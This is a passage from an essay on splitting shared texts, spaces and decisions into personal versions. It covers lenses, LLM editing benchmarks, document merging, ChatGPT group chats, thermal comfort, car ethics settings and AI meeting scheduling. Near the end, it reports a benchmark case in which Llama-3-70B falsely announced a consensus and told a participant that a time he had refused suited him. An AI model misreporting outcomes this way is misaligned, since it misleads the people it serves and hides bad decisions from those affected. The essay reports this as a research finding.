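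People who use the same model separately can end up with similar texts without knowing it. The range of opinion narrows, but nobody gains common knowledge. A public debate makes both sides' arguments common knowledge without making anyone agree, so a group can have common knowledge without uniform opinions. Gârbacea would require personalized systems to show each user diverse viewpoints. This could broaden what Maria reads, but she still wouldn't know what Tom has read.

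### A common core with private additions

Individual versions can share a common core, such as the group's approved decisions at the top of every personal summary. Then only the few sentences where common knowledge matters are identical for everyone.

Identical sentences alone do not create common knowledge. If nothing marks the core, Maria cannot tell whether the system wrote a sentence for everyone or only for her, so she will still have doubts about Tom. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of residents who each see an act of vandalism through a crack in their drapes. They all know what happened, but none can see the others watching, so their knowledge remains private.

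The core therefore needs a label that people have reason to trust, such as "All twelve participants received this passage". If Tom could remove the passage with a personal template, Maria could no longer rely on the label, even if he never removed it. If somebody corrects the core after half the group has read it, everyone needs to know, including those who saw only the corrected version.

Private additions can also undermine the core. Suppose Tom's summary adds, accurately, that the finance officer will consider exceptions for large customers. Tom might take this as permission to discount. If Maria knows such additions are possible, she may doubt that he will hold the price, even though she is certain he read the decision. Exceptions to a shared decision therefore belong in the core, where everyone can see them.

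Even a reliable label guarantees only that everyone received the passage. Maria does not know whether Tom opened it, and if they exchange read receipts, each receipt again needs its own confirmation. When acting alone would be very harmful, the chair can read the core aloud before the meeting ends and wait for objections. For smaller risks the label may be enough, since Maria needs to be only 60 per cent sure that Tom will hold the price.

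## Shared documents and shared chat replies

People read the common core of a summary but don't edit it, so a system can protect it by refusing changes. Many shared documents stay open for editing, and these can be hard to split for writers even when they are easy to split for readers, because a change in one personal version has to reach the others. Two companies can read the same contract in French and in Korean, or in full and in plain language, without interfering with each other. But if one of them changes the delivery time in its own version, the contract itself and everyone else's version have to change too.

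### Editing a source through a view

Database researchers call this the view-update problem. An office worker may see only part of the company's database on her screen, and the software has to turn each change she makes there into a change to the database. Bancilhon and Spyratos (1981), in *Update Semantics of Relational Views*, point out that several database changes could usually produce the same change on the screen, so the software needs a rule for picking one.

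They set two conditions for the database change. It must be consistent, meaning the screen afterwards shows what the user asked for. It must also be acceptable, meaning the database stays the same if the request leaves the screen the same. In their example of an unacceptable change, a user asks to replace a manager who doesn't run the department in question. Nothing on the screen changes, but the software adds an employee to every department.

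Even when both conditions are met, the software can still carry out a user's change in more than one way. The example database records which department each employee works in and who manages each department. Suppose each manager runs one department, and a user who sees only departments and managers swaps the managers of sales and research. The software could leave the employees in their departments, which gives them a new manager, or keep them with their manager, which moves them to the other department. The user's screen looks the same either way.

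Bancilhon and Spyratos describe the choice in terms of a complement, a second view that, together with the first, determines the whole database. The software holds the complement fixed while the user edits the view. *Re-looking at the View Update Problem* (2022) traces this rule to the intuition that an edit to a view shouldn't change information outside it. But there is more than one way to define what is outside it. In the example, the complement can be the list of who works in which department or the list of who works for which manager. Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that a view has a unique smallest complement only if it shows everything or nothing, so for any other view somebody has to choose the complement.

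### Get and put

Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, treat the two directions as a pair of functions, which they call a lens. The function get makes a view from a source s. The function put takes an edited view v and the old source and returns a new source, put(v, s). It needs the old source because the view omits some of the source's information. In one of their examples, the source is an address book with phone numbers and web addresses, and the view shows only the phone numbers. If someone changes Pat's number in the view, put keeps Pat's web address. If someone adds Jo, put fills in a default web address because the old source has none for Jo.

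A well-behaved lens obeys two laws:

- PutGet: get(put(v, s)) = v. An edit that someone puts back must reappear when the system makes the view again.
- GetPut: put(get(s), s) = s. Putting back an unedited view must change nothing.

PutGet corresponds to Bancilhon and Spyratos's consistent changes and GetPut to their acceptable ones. A read-only view obeys both laws trivially, because its put accepts only the unedited view. This is why the laws were irrelevant to translating a speech for twelve listeners.

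### A contract in plain language

Suppose a contract gives a supplier 10 working days to deliver. If a period is within one working day of a whole number of weeks, a plain-language view shows it as "about two weeks", "about three weeks" and so on. Otherwise it shows the exact number of days. So get(10) is "about two weeks".

Someone at the supplier now changes the view to "about three weeks". Sources of 14, 15 and 16 working days would all give that view, so PutGet allows any of them. GetPut doesn't narrow the choice, since it applies only to unedited views. The table compares three rules the system could use. It shows what happens to a contract period that starts at 10 or 11 days when the reader changes the view to three weeks and then back to two.

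| Rule for put | Starting from 10 | Starting from 11 | Saving an unedited view of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write whole weeks | 10 → 15 → 10 | 11 → 15 → 10 | 10 |
| Make the smallest change that fits | 10 → 14 → 11 | 11 → 14 → 11 | 11 |
| Keep the distance from a whole number of weeks | 10 → 15 → 10 | 11 → 16 → 11 | 11 |

The first rule violates GetPut. If the contract says 11 days, anyone who opens the plain-language version and saves it unchanged leaves the supplier with one day fewer.

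The second rule obeys both laws, but a reader who makes an edit and then reverses it can turn a 10-day contract into an 11-day one. Foster and colleagues' optional third law, PutPut, rules this out by requiring a second edit to completely overwrite the first. Bancilhon and Spyratos also rule it out, by requiring that users be able to cancel every update. Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update Semantics and Relational Views"*, replied that dropping this requirement makes other reasonable translations available. The smallest change is a plausible translation here, since a buyer who liked 10 days would rather have 14 than 15.

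The third rule passes every test in the table. Its complement is the distance from a whole number of weeks, which the system holds fixed.

None of this makes 15 the right number. Suppose the supplier owes 500 euros for each working day of delay, and the goods arrive on day 16. It then owes 1,000 euros if the system wrote 14, 500 euros if it wrote 15, and nothing if it wrote 16. Both companies would have read "about three weeks" in all three cases. The lens laws make the software predictable, but they don't determine which company should bear the cost, and a programmer who picks a rule for put makes that decision for both. The system would do better to ask the supplier for an exact figure and show it to the buyer as a proposal. Each company can still have its own wording of the view, but both must accept the same number of days.

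### When a language model writes the view

The contract's view follows a fixed rule and leaves out at most a day or so, but a summary written by a language model leaves out far more. A huge number of different 40-page contracts could fit the same 300-word summary, so editing a sentence in the summary doesn't settle most of the underlying clause. If a reader adds "the buyer can return damaged goods", the system has to supply a deadline, a rule about postage and a definition of damage. Using defaults for these could cost one side money, unlike the harmless default for Jo's web address.

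Language models can also produce a different summary each time they run. PutGet then fails even if the contract was updated perfectly to reflect the edit, because the new summary rarely repeats the edited one word for word. We could relax the law to require only the same meaning, but then something has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and a model doing this can make mistakes too.

A more practical design stores the generated summary and links each sentence to the clauses it is based on. An edit to a sentence becomes a suggested change to those clauses. An unedited summary leaves the document unchanged, so GetPut holds by construction. The model could still damage other parts of the document while rewriting the clauses.

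### How well models edit documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by using edits that can be undone. For example, they asked a model to split a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and then asked it in a new session to merge the files back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original accounts. Each test chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and a program compared the content with the original after every pair. The documents came from 52 fields, including recipes, music notation and computer code.

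| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These were the best of 19 models, which on average lost about half of the content. Models got through some rounds almost perfectly, then lost 10 points or more in a single round. Such drops accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. The weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly altered it. Alterations are worse in a contract, because a reader may notice a missing clause but has little reason to suspect a changed number.

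The test was deliberately harsh. Most of its edits reorganized a whole document, which is much harder than changing 10 days to 15, and nobody checked the results along the way. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls it a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the errors with verification steps and specialized tools. Strong models lost less than 1 per cent on average in Python code. Scores are also rising quickly. GPT-4o, which finished at 14.7, is 16 months older than GPT-5.4.

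Newer models do well on single requests. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word and checked whether the requested change was made and specified surrounding content was preserved. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1 per cent of the tasks, while three human participants averaged 82.8 per cent. On tasks that combined several edits, the scores were 84.4 and 69.4 per cent. The other systems scored much lower. Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol passed 66.7 per cent, and the weakest system passed 44.5 per cent.

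Some failures in Word look like successes. An agent may type a bullet character in front of each line instead of creating a list. The printed page is a view of the document, and it looks the same either way, but Word doesn't recognize the typed bullets as a list, so later changes to the list's levels won't work.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks, including some that draw on several files. The best combination tested, GPT-5.5 with Codex, completed 67.1 per cent of 210 tasks. One common failure was destructive editing, such as breaking a spreadsheet's formulas or turning a structured table into plain text. Models can also make the requested change correctly but alter too much else. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), a version of GPT-5.5 repaired 82.3 per cent of faulty programs at the first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large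 as those of Claude Opus 4.7. The models had been told only to fix the bug. The researchers also tried asking them to preserve everything else.

An error rate of 13 per cent on demanding requests may be tolerable for one person editing alone, because she can check the result. In a group, each error reaches everybody, and if twelve people make two edits each, the document goes through more edits than it did in the test by Laban and colleagues. The person who asked for the edit may also be unable to see the error. For example, if her plain-language view leaves out the warranty, she won't notice that the model has altered it. A system that lets people edit through views should therefore show them what changed in the source before it saves the edit.

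### Many copies of one text

When people edit the same online document at the same time, each usually works on a local copy, because waiting for a distant server after every keystroke would be tiresome. The editor then has to bring these copies back to the same state.

Suppose the text is "We deliver in 10 days". Ann inserts "working " after the 17th character, just before "days". At the same moment, Bob inserts "will " after the third character. Bob's edit needs no change when it reaches Ann's computer. When Ann's edit reaches Bob's computer, his five new characters have shifted the text after them, so the software inserts "working " after the 22nd character instead. Both copies then read "We will deliver in 10 working days". This method is called operational transformation. Another approach gives every character a permanent identifier, so that Ann's edit refers to particular characters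 and needs no adjustment.

Both methods guarantee that everyone ends up with the same text, but it may be text that nobody wants. If Ann replaces "10" with "14" while Bob replaces it with "16", a simple text editor may keep both insertions, and every copy then reads "1416 working days". An editor that treats the number as a single value might keep whichever edit came later. The contract would then make sense, but timing is a poor reason to choose one number over the other.

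Ann and Bob each have a copy so that both can type without delay, but they still share one document, and the editor must keep the copies in sync. Synchronized copies can still differ in some ways. Foster and colleagues developed lenses for Harmony, a program that could synchronize bookmarks between different web browsers. It translated each browser's file into a common format, passed on the changes and translated the result back. People could use the browser they preferred while sharing one set of bookmarks.

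### Forking and merging

A group can split a document for writers as well as readers by forking it, which means making a copy that develops separately. The supplier and the buyer can each take the draft contract and rewrite it as they please. While the two forks remain separate, neither company has to accept the other's edits.

They can't sign two different contracts, though, so they eventually have to merge the forks. Programmers do this routinely with software that compares both versions with their common original. If only one side has changed a passage, the software takes the change. If both have changed it in different ways, the software reports a conflict and someone has to decide.

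| Clause | Original | Supplier's fork | Buyer's fork | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 working days | 15 working days | 10 working days | 15 working days |
| Payment | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 60 days |
| Warranty | 12 months | 6 months | 24 months | Conflict |

The warranty is the familiar aggregation problem, which the forks only postponed. The problem in the other two rows is easier to miss because the software merges them without flagging a conflict. But the buyer never agreed to wait 15 days for the goods, and the supplier never agreed to wait 60 days for the money. When one side leaves a clause unchanged, an automatic merge treats that as consent to the other side's edits. This is often reasonable when two colleagues work on different chapters of a manual, but it is a mistake when the clauses are part of one bargain.

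Conflicts also increase faster than edits. If one side changes a of a document's n clauses at random and the other independently changes b, their changes will overlap in ab/n clauses on average. In a document with 100 clauses, the average overlap is one clause if each side changes 10 and four if each changes 20, so doubling the edits quadruples the conflicts. Real edits cluster in the clauses people care about, which makes the overlap larger.

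An AI system could do much of the merging, such as listing the conflicts and suggesting compromises, but merging is difficult for current models. When Laban and colleagues compared types of edit, GPT-5.2 scored markedly lower on tasks that involved splitting and merging than on local changes to the text.

Some forks never need merging, because nobody later has to sign, publish or act on a single version. A teacher can adapt a colleague's lesson plan for her own class, and a company can turn one template into separate contracts for two customers. The people using these versions don't have to agree on them. Forks may still take work to maintain, because anyone who finds a legal error in the template has to correct it in both contracts.

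### One reply for a group chat

An AI reply in a group chat is shorter than a contract, and nobody edits it afterwards. It can still be hard to split into individual versions, because the next person to write may be responding to it.

OpenAI tried a single shared reply in ChatGPT's group chats. The company announced a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (13 November 2025), and a week later it said it would extend group chats to users worldwide. People could invite others through a link, plan a trip or draft an outline together, and have ChatGPT join in. If someone added a friend to an existing conversation, ChatGPT copied the conversation into a new group chat and left the original unchanged. This fork needed no merge, since the owner could carry on privately without affecting the group.

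In a ChatGPT group chat, every member saw the same replies. ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory, the information it keeps about a user from earlier conversations. Members could give it instructions about tone or personality, but these applied to the whole chat, so members who disagreed about tone had to settle on one. Safety settings also applied to the whole chat, so if one member was under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone.

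OpenAI began retiring group chats in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026. Since then, nobody has been able to create or join one. Existing chats became read-only in the UK, while people elsewhere could still send messages for the time being. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* describes the feature as a pilot and gives simplifying the product as the reason for ending it. OpenAI says it will apply what it learned to features that can serve more people, and that it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative. It doesn't mention conflicts between members' preferences, so the retirement isn't evidence of whether shared replies satisfied groups.

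In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Human–Multi-AI Collaborative Group Chats*, a user proposed that each person bring their own ChatGPT, with its memory and preferences, to a group chat. Each assistant would work for one person, but everyone would still read the same conversation.

### A private reply for each member

A group chat could go further and send each member a different reply that only they can see. Suppose four friends are planning a weekend away and one of them asks the AI where they should go. Alice hates flying, so the reply she sees suggests Ghent and Lyon, both of which she can reach by train. Bob is short of money, so the reply he sees suggests Ghent and a cheap hotel by the river in Porto.

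Bob writes to the group, "The hotel by the river looks perfect." Alice has never heard of the hotel. Before the friends can compare places, they have to tell one another what their assistants suggested, probably by pasting the private replies into the chat. The group then has four versions of the reply to read instead of one, and gets them later than if the reply had been shared from the start.

The problem grows as the conversation goes on, because people respond to the replies they see. After a few rounds, the friends have four different conversations containing the same human messages. If Alice asks the price of a hotel suggested only to Bob, the assistant can either reveal part of Bob's private reply or leave her question unanswered.

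Private replies do have the clear advantage that an assistant can use what it knows about Bob's debts to help him find something affordable without mentioning them to his friends. A shared reply that took his finances into account might reveal the debts, for instance by ruling out every expensive city without an obvious reason. OpenAI avoided this risk by leaving personal memory out of group chats, but this meant that Bob had to bring up his budget himself or go without advice that fitted it.

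Private replies work best for questions whose answers don't affect the group's discussion. For example, Alice can privately ask how long the train to Lyon takes, or have a friend's message translated. To help the friends choose a destination, the assistant could post one list of places with prices and travel times, and add a private note for each person. Alice's note might list the places she can reach by train, and Bob's the ones he can afford. The friends would then discuss the same list, and each would know that the others had it too.

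The notes could still affect the discussion. If every note makes the strongest case for its reader's favourite, the friends may come back to the chat more attached to different places. If the notes only add facts, Alice may realize that Lyon suits her better than she thought, and the group may find it easier to agree. Bob will never read Alice's note, so he can't tell which kind she received and has reason to want the same rules for everybody's notes.

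## Physical actions and shared spaces

A chat assistant can easily send four friends four private notes, because software can copy a text and reword each copy. The temperature of a room and the position of a frying pan can't be copied this way. After a household robot tidies the kitchen, everyone who wants the pan has to look in the same place.

Suppose Ann, who is tall, wants the pan on the top shelf, while Bob wants it in a drawer. The household can buy a second pan, which costs money and takes up cupboard space. If Ann and Bob cook on different days, the robot can move the pan every night to suit the next day's cook. Taking turns works for them because only one person needs the pan at a time. It would help little in the meeting room, where all twelve people would sit through an hour at 19 degrees and then an hour at 24. The robot could also leave the pan on the shelf and tell Bob where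 it is. This personal guidance helps if Bob can't find the pan, but not if he can't reach it.

Heating is a good test of how much such remedies help, because engineers have spent decades studying how many people a single temperature satisfies.

### How many people one temperature satisfies

The usual method comes from the Danish engineer Ole Fanger, who published it around 1970. His model predicts how a group of people would rate a room on average, on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). This predicted mean vote (PMV) depends on air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. A second formula turns it into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), the share of people who would vote at least two points away from neutral:

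PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

When PMV is 0, the exponential equals 1 and PPD is 5 per cent. When PMV is 0.5 or −0.5, the exponential is about 0.945 and PPD is about 10 per cent. When PMV is 1 or −1, PPD reaches 26 per cent. PPD never falls to zero, because a group that feels neutral on average can still include some people who feel cool and others who feel warm.

An experiment by the American researcher F. H. Rohles shows these differences. He had 1,600 people sit in a climate chamber for three hours in standard clothing, 80 at each of 20 temperatures. *A larger statistical basis and a wider application area* (Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink, 2022) compares the participants' votes with Fanger's formula. The table covers five of the temperatures.

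| Temperature (°C) | Cold or cool | Slightly cool | Comfortable | Slightly warm | Warm or hot | Dissatisfied (%) | Fanger's formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2 | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 45.0 | 26.1 |
| 24.4 | 7 | 19 | 47 | 7 | 0 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| 25.6 | 2 | 13 | 46 | 16 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 26.7 | 1 | 5 | 48 | 18 | 8 | 11.3 | 5.9 |
| 27.8 | 0 | 3 | 32 | 31 | 14 | 17.5 | 10.5 |

The best temperature was 25.6 degrees, which left five of the 80 people dissatisfied. Two of them felt cool and three felt warm, so turning the heating up would have helped the two but made the three more uncomfortable.

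In real buildings the model does much worse. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, compared its predictions with 56,771 votes from a database of more than 50 field studies. The model predicted the right category, out of seven, 34 per cent of the time. Where it predicted a neutral vote, about 25 per cent of people called the conditions unacceptable, compared with 5 per cent in the formula. Calling a room unacceptable isn't quite the same as voting two points from neutral, and Fanger designed the model for groups, not individuals. But its predictions of group averages were also off by about one point on the scale.

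The errors come mainly from predicting how people feel. When Cheung and colleagues used people's own reported sensations, the formula came within 8 percentage points of the observed complaints for sensations between slightly cool and slightly warm. Tartarini and Schiavon (2025), in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models*, advise using the model only for PMV values between −0.5 and 0.5. They also found that 68 per cent of people who felt slightly warm wanted to be cooler, although the formula counts them as satisfied. The latest edition of the international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), still relies on both measures and has dropped some of its text on adaptation and diversity.

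An AI system could avoid much of this error by asking people how they feel or learning from their past complaints, but it would still have to set a single temperature for the whole room.

### Heating and cooling one person

The temperature in a building isn't quite uniform, however. *Occupant comfort and behavior* (Kim, Bauman and colleagues, 2019) reports differences of up to 2.9 degrees between desks in one office building during the same hour. An assistant could offer the warmer desks to people who like warmth, though it would soon run out of good matches.

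Personal heating and cooling devices allow more individual variation within a shared space. Of the six inputs to Fanger's model, clothing and activity already differ from person to person. A desk fan adds a third by changing the air speed around one body, and a heated panel adds a fourth by changing the temperature of a nearby surface. A heated chair warms its user mostly by contact. Everyone still shares roughly the same air temperature and humidity.

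Kim and colleagues gave 37 office workers in California chairs with heating strips and small fans, which each person used for at least 12 weeks. Air temperatures were mostly between 21.9 and 25.3 degrees. The workers rated conditions acceptable or slightly acceptable in 96 per cent of 4,655 short surveys. The target in the American comfort standard is 80 per cent, which Kim and colleagues say fewer than half of surveyed buildings achieve. Each chair used at most 14 watts for heating and 3.6 for its fans.

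The chairs may not fully explain why so few people found conditions unacceptable, because the trial had no control group and the building also had an app that adjusted the thermostat in response to occupants' votes. People wanted to be cooler in 17 per cent of the surveys and warmer in 13 per cent, so "acceptable" conditions were not always ideal. Most of those who found conditions unacceptable were too cold, because the chair's heating couldn't make up for strong air conditioning.

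In a British trial reported in *Analysis of the Thermal Comfort and Energy Performance of a Thermal Chair*, 19 of 44 participants were satisfied before they received a heated chair, and 34 were satisfied afterwards. They set their chairs to temperatures ranging from 29 to 45 degrees, so no single setting could have matched everyone's choice.

A German trial that did have a control group was less encouraging. In the winter of 2022/23, the government limited heating in public offices to 19 degrees to save gas. For *Local personalized heating in a field study* (2025), Warthmann, Syndicus and colleagues gave seven university employees a heated chair and two heating plates, one on the desk and one under it. Eight other employees had no devices. The devices warmed people's hands and legs, but overall comfort did not improve significantly. With 15 participants, the trial could easily have missed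 a modest benefit. The offices were also warmer than planned, at about 20 degrees on average, and most people felt neither warm nor cold even without the devices. Four of the seven people with devices were women, compared with one of the eight in the control group.

The German equipment could draw up to 281 watts per person, or almost 3.4 kilowatts for twelve people. Small chairs can save energy overall if the building then needs less heating and cooling. Warthmann and colleagues cite simulations in which each degree added to the permitted temperature range cuts a building's energy use for heating, ventilation and air conditioning by about 10 per cent. But the wider range has to be decided for the whole building, and the occupants have to accept it.

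### How much disagreement a device can absorb

Whether personal devices can end a dispute over the thermostat depends on how far apart people's preferences are. Suppose every device can make up for a room that is up to h degrees too cold for its user or up to c degrees too warm. Someone who prefers p degrees is then comfortable whenever the room temperature t satisfies

p − h ≤ t ≤ p + c

A temperature that suits everyone exists if the highest and lowest preferences differ by no more than h + c.

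In the meeting room, preferences range from 19 to 24 degrees, a difference of 5. One early study that Warthmann and colleagues review found that heated chairs could keep people comfortable in a room 3 degrees cooler, so this example uses h = 3. If fans can make up for 2 degrees, the only setting that works is 21. The person who prefers 24 uses a heated chair, and the person who prefers 19 uses a fan. If the fans make up for only 1 degree, no setting works and one degree of disagreement remains.

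If the chairs could make up for 5 degrees of cold, any setting from 19 to 21 would work. The group could then choose the cheapest, which in winter is 19. But a visitor who likes 22 degrees and doesn't have one of the chairs would be uncomfortable anywhere in that range, so the group would again have to weigh one person's comfort against other people's.

People at work can put on another jumper but can take off only so much, so clothing works like a device with a large h and a small c. This is an argument for keeping shared rooms fairly cool, but it holds only if people adjust what they wear, and the participants in the German trial hardly did.

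### Separate sounds and images

Sound and light are easier to divide than warm air, because technology can direct them to one person. Headphones are the most common example. Directional loudspeakers, which some museums use, concentrate sound on a small area so that visitors at one exhibit don't hear the commentary on the next. Some of these loudspeakers emit a narrow beam of ultrasound that becomes audible as it travels through the air.

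A screen can also show different images to people standing side by side. In June 2022 Delta launched a display at Detroit's airport that shows up to 100 travellers their own flight information at the same time. According to IEEE Spectrum, each pixel sends light of different colours and brightness in different directions. Travellers opt in by scanning their boarding pass, and the system then tracks their position to send each of them the right image. Delta's undated page *The PARALLEL REALITY™ experience* lists Detroit as the only airport with the display.

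| Device | What it separates | Main limit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | Sound for each wearer | Wearers may not hear one another | Everyday |
| Directional loudspeaker | Sound for each small area | People in the same spot hear the same thing, and some sound spreads | Museums and exhibitions |
| Per-viewer display | The image each person sees | The system has to track every viewer | One airport, from 2022 |

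These devices change what reaches each person, but not the event or action behind it. Two passengers on the same flight can read the departure time in French and Korean, but the plane can't leave ten minutes later for only the one still at security. Augmented-reality glasses could show Bob a frying pan in his favourite drawer, but he would find nothing there when he reached for it.

A heated chair actually makes its user warmer, rather than only seeming to. The heating system still has one setting, much as an office stays noisy when someone wears headphones. The chair lets its user partly escape compulsory consumption of the shared temperature, within the few degrees it can cover.

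### A car that puts its owner first

A self-driving car seems easier to personalize than a meeting room because it has one owner, who can choose the music and her seat position without affecting anyone outside. Her choices would affect other people if she could also set how the car weighs her life against theirs in an unavoidable crash. Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, imagines a car that swerves to save several people and kills one person standing in its new path. The owner's choice of settings can therefore have a fatal externality for someone who had no say in it.

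In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that even the owners would be better off without a choice of ethics setting. They compared personal settings with a mandatory one that minimizes expected harm to everyone affected. If owners can choose, each reduces their own risk by having the car protect its passengers first, whatever other owners do. But when everyone does this, each owner faces more danger from everyone else's cars, and they all end up worse off, like the colleagues who each chose the inflammatory news feed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

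In this example with invented numbers, Ann and Bob each have a 3 in 100,000 chance of dying in such a crash when both cars are set to "fewest deaths". If one of them switches to "passengers first", that person's risk falls by 1 in 100,000 and the other's rises by 2 in 100,000. The table shows each owner's risk per 100,000.

| | Bob: fewest deaths | Bob: passengers first |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: fewest deaths | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 5, Bob 2 |
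| Ann: passengers first | Ann 2, Bob 5 | Ann 4, Bob 4 |

Ann lowers her own risk by 1 if her car puts its passengers first, whatever Bob chooses, and the same is true for Bob. If both do this, each has a risk of 4, but each would have a risk of 3 if both cars were set to "fewest deaths". A law requiring that setting in every car would make both of them safer.

### Does the dilemma need selfish owners?

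The example assumes that Ann cares only about her own risk. Suppose instead that she gives Bob's risk a weight of α, where 0 means she ignores it and 1 means it matters as much as hers. Switching to "passengers first" lowers her own risk by 1 and raises Bob's by 2, which she counts as 2α, so she switches only if α is below 0.5.

The dilemma therefore doesn't require complete selfishness, since owners who care about a stranger's life 40 per cent as much as their own would still fall into it. If switching benefits the owner by b and harms others by c, owners switch when α, the weight they give to a stranger's life relative to their own, is below b/c. The greater the harm relative to the benefit, the less concern for strangers is needed to prevent the dilemma. If protecting one passenger kills five other people, for example, a weight above 0.2 is enough.

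Surveys suggest that many people would switch. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that most people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers. Answers about an imaginary car are weak evidence of what people would buy, but they do suggest that people can approve of a rule they wouldn't follow voluntarily.

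The harm can begin even when only some owners are selfish. In a large population with the same payoffs, suppose 30 per cent of owners put passengers first and the extra danger spreads evenly. Those owners then face a risk of 2.6 per 100,000, while everyone else faces 3.6. Owners who would gladly accept "fewest deaths" if others did might switch to avoid being taken advantage of.

Another weakness of the argument is that it assumes car owners mainly endanger one another. Suppose all the extra danger falls on pedestrians who own no car. If Ann and Bob both put passengers first, each has a risk of 2 instead of 3, and neither has a selfish reason to want a mandatory rule. If a share s of the extra danger falls on other owners, each owner's risk is 2 + 2s when everyone puts passengers first, which exceeds 3 only if s is more than half. Below that, the owners aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, and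 the case for a common rule has to rest on the pedestrians' right not to bear the risk.

### The case for letting owners choose

The best argument for personal settings is that people would disagree about what is right even if nobody were selfish. One owner may think it wrong to steer into a bystander to save five other people, while another may think it wrong not to. A mandatory setting forces one of them to travel in a car that could kill someone in a way she considers wrong. The philosopher Jason Millar defends giving owners a say by comparing the choice to medical care, where doctors need a patient's consent.

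The comparison between patients and car owners works when the owner's choice endangers only herself. A patient who refuses an operation mainly risks her own health, and an owner travelling alone could similarly tell her car never to save her by hitting a pedestrian. A common rule could allow this by letting owners accept more risk than it requires, but never shift more onto others. If a child were in the back seat, she would also be choosing for the child. And when the car must hit either one bystander or five, her consent doesn't help decide which, because everyone in danger is outside the car.

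Defenders of personal settings also argue that an owner who picks the setting can answer for its consequences, as drivers answer for their driving now. This would make it clearer whom to blame after a crash, although the manufacturer would still share responsibility for offering the setting. Being able to blame the owner also does not reduce the risk to bystanders.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) argues for a hybrid of personal and mandatory ethics settings, while *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither. But a car without these settings still has to brake or steer in an emergency, and the engineers who program its response influence who gets hurt, as they do in ordinary traffic. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, it can take only one path, and moving further out makes the cyclist safer but increases the danger to oncoming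 drivers.

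## Decisions and rules that bind everyone

A car can take only one path past a cyclist, but it can warn its passenger of the swerve with a message and the driver behind with an indicator light. Decisions that a group makes can also reach each member in a different form. A decision has three parts:

- Content: what the group has decided.
- Application: what the decision requires of each person.
- Explanation: the reasons each person receives for it.

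Suppose the twelve participants settle on Tuesday at 14:00 for their next meeting. They all attend the same meeting, but how the decision applies to each of them can differ. The engineer has to bring test results, the finance officer may leave early, and a participant in Seoul must join by video at 22:00. An assistant can remind one person the day before and another ten minutes before. It can also tell someone who asked for Thursday that the room was taken, and leave that detail out for the others.

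### How well assistants schedule a meeting

In the scheduling test by Yang and colleagues, part of a benchmark called Muses-Bench, each simulated participant talks to the assistant in a private session. The assistant reads all the messages and picks one time for everyone. Each participant then gets a personal update covering only their own requests and the shared information they are allowed to see. In half of the 216 scenarios, participants give their availability at the start; in the rest, they reveal some of it only when asked.

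Among the 26 models, the share of meetings set at a time that suited every required attendee ranged from 22.9 per cent for Llama-3-70B to 80.1 per cent for GLM-5.3. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 69.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.5 per cent.

To find out what made the task hard, Yang and colleagues gave four models the same scenarios with a single organizer, who answered for everyone using their calendars. The table shows the percentage of meetings each model scheduled successfully.

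| Model | All availability given: participants speak | All availability given: organizer speaks | Some availability hidden: participants speak | Some availability hidden: organizer speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 | 89.7 | 59.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 94.4 | 56.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 76.9 | 50.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 85.9 |

The constraints were identical, so much of the difficulty came from keeping track of several people. Success also fell as groups grew from two members to 20.

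In one failure, a participant, Rupert, refused Wednesday at 10:30 because of critical maintenance work. Llama-3-70B still announced a consensus on that time and wrote to Rupert that it worked for him too. A personal message can therefore hide a bad decision from the person it affects most.

The success rates depend partly on the language model that played the participants. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a weaker one, the rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. The test measures compliance with a fixed rule, not how well a model weighs one person's preferences against another's.

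Explaining the choice of date could also reveal private information, since someone may be unavailable on Thursdays for medical reasons. Another part of Muses-Bench tests whether models keep restricted information from people who aren't entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9, but it gave authorized users what they asked for only 60.4 per cent of the time. Some of the simulated users lied about their authority or applied pressure, so the test was harsher than a colleague's question about why Thursday was ruled out.

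### Explanations that make different promises

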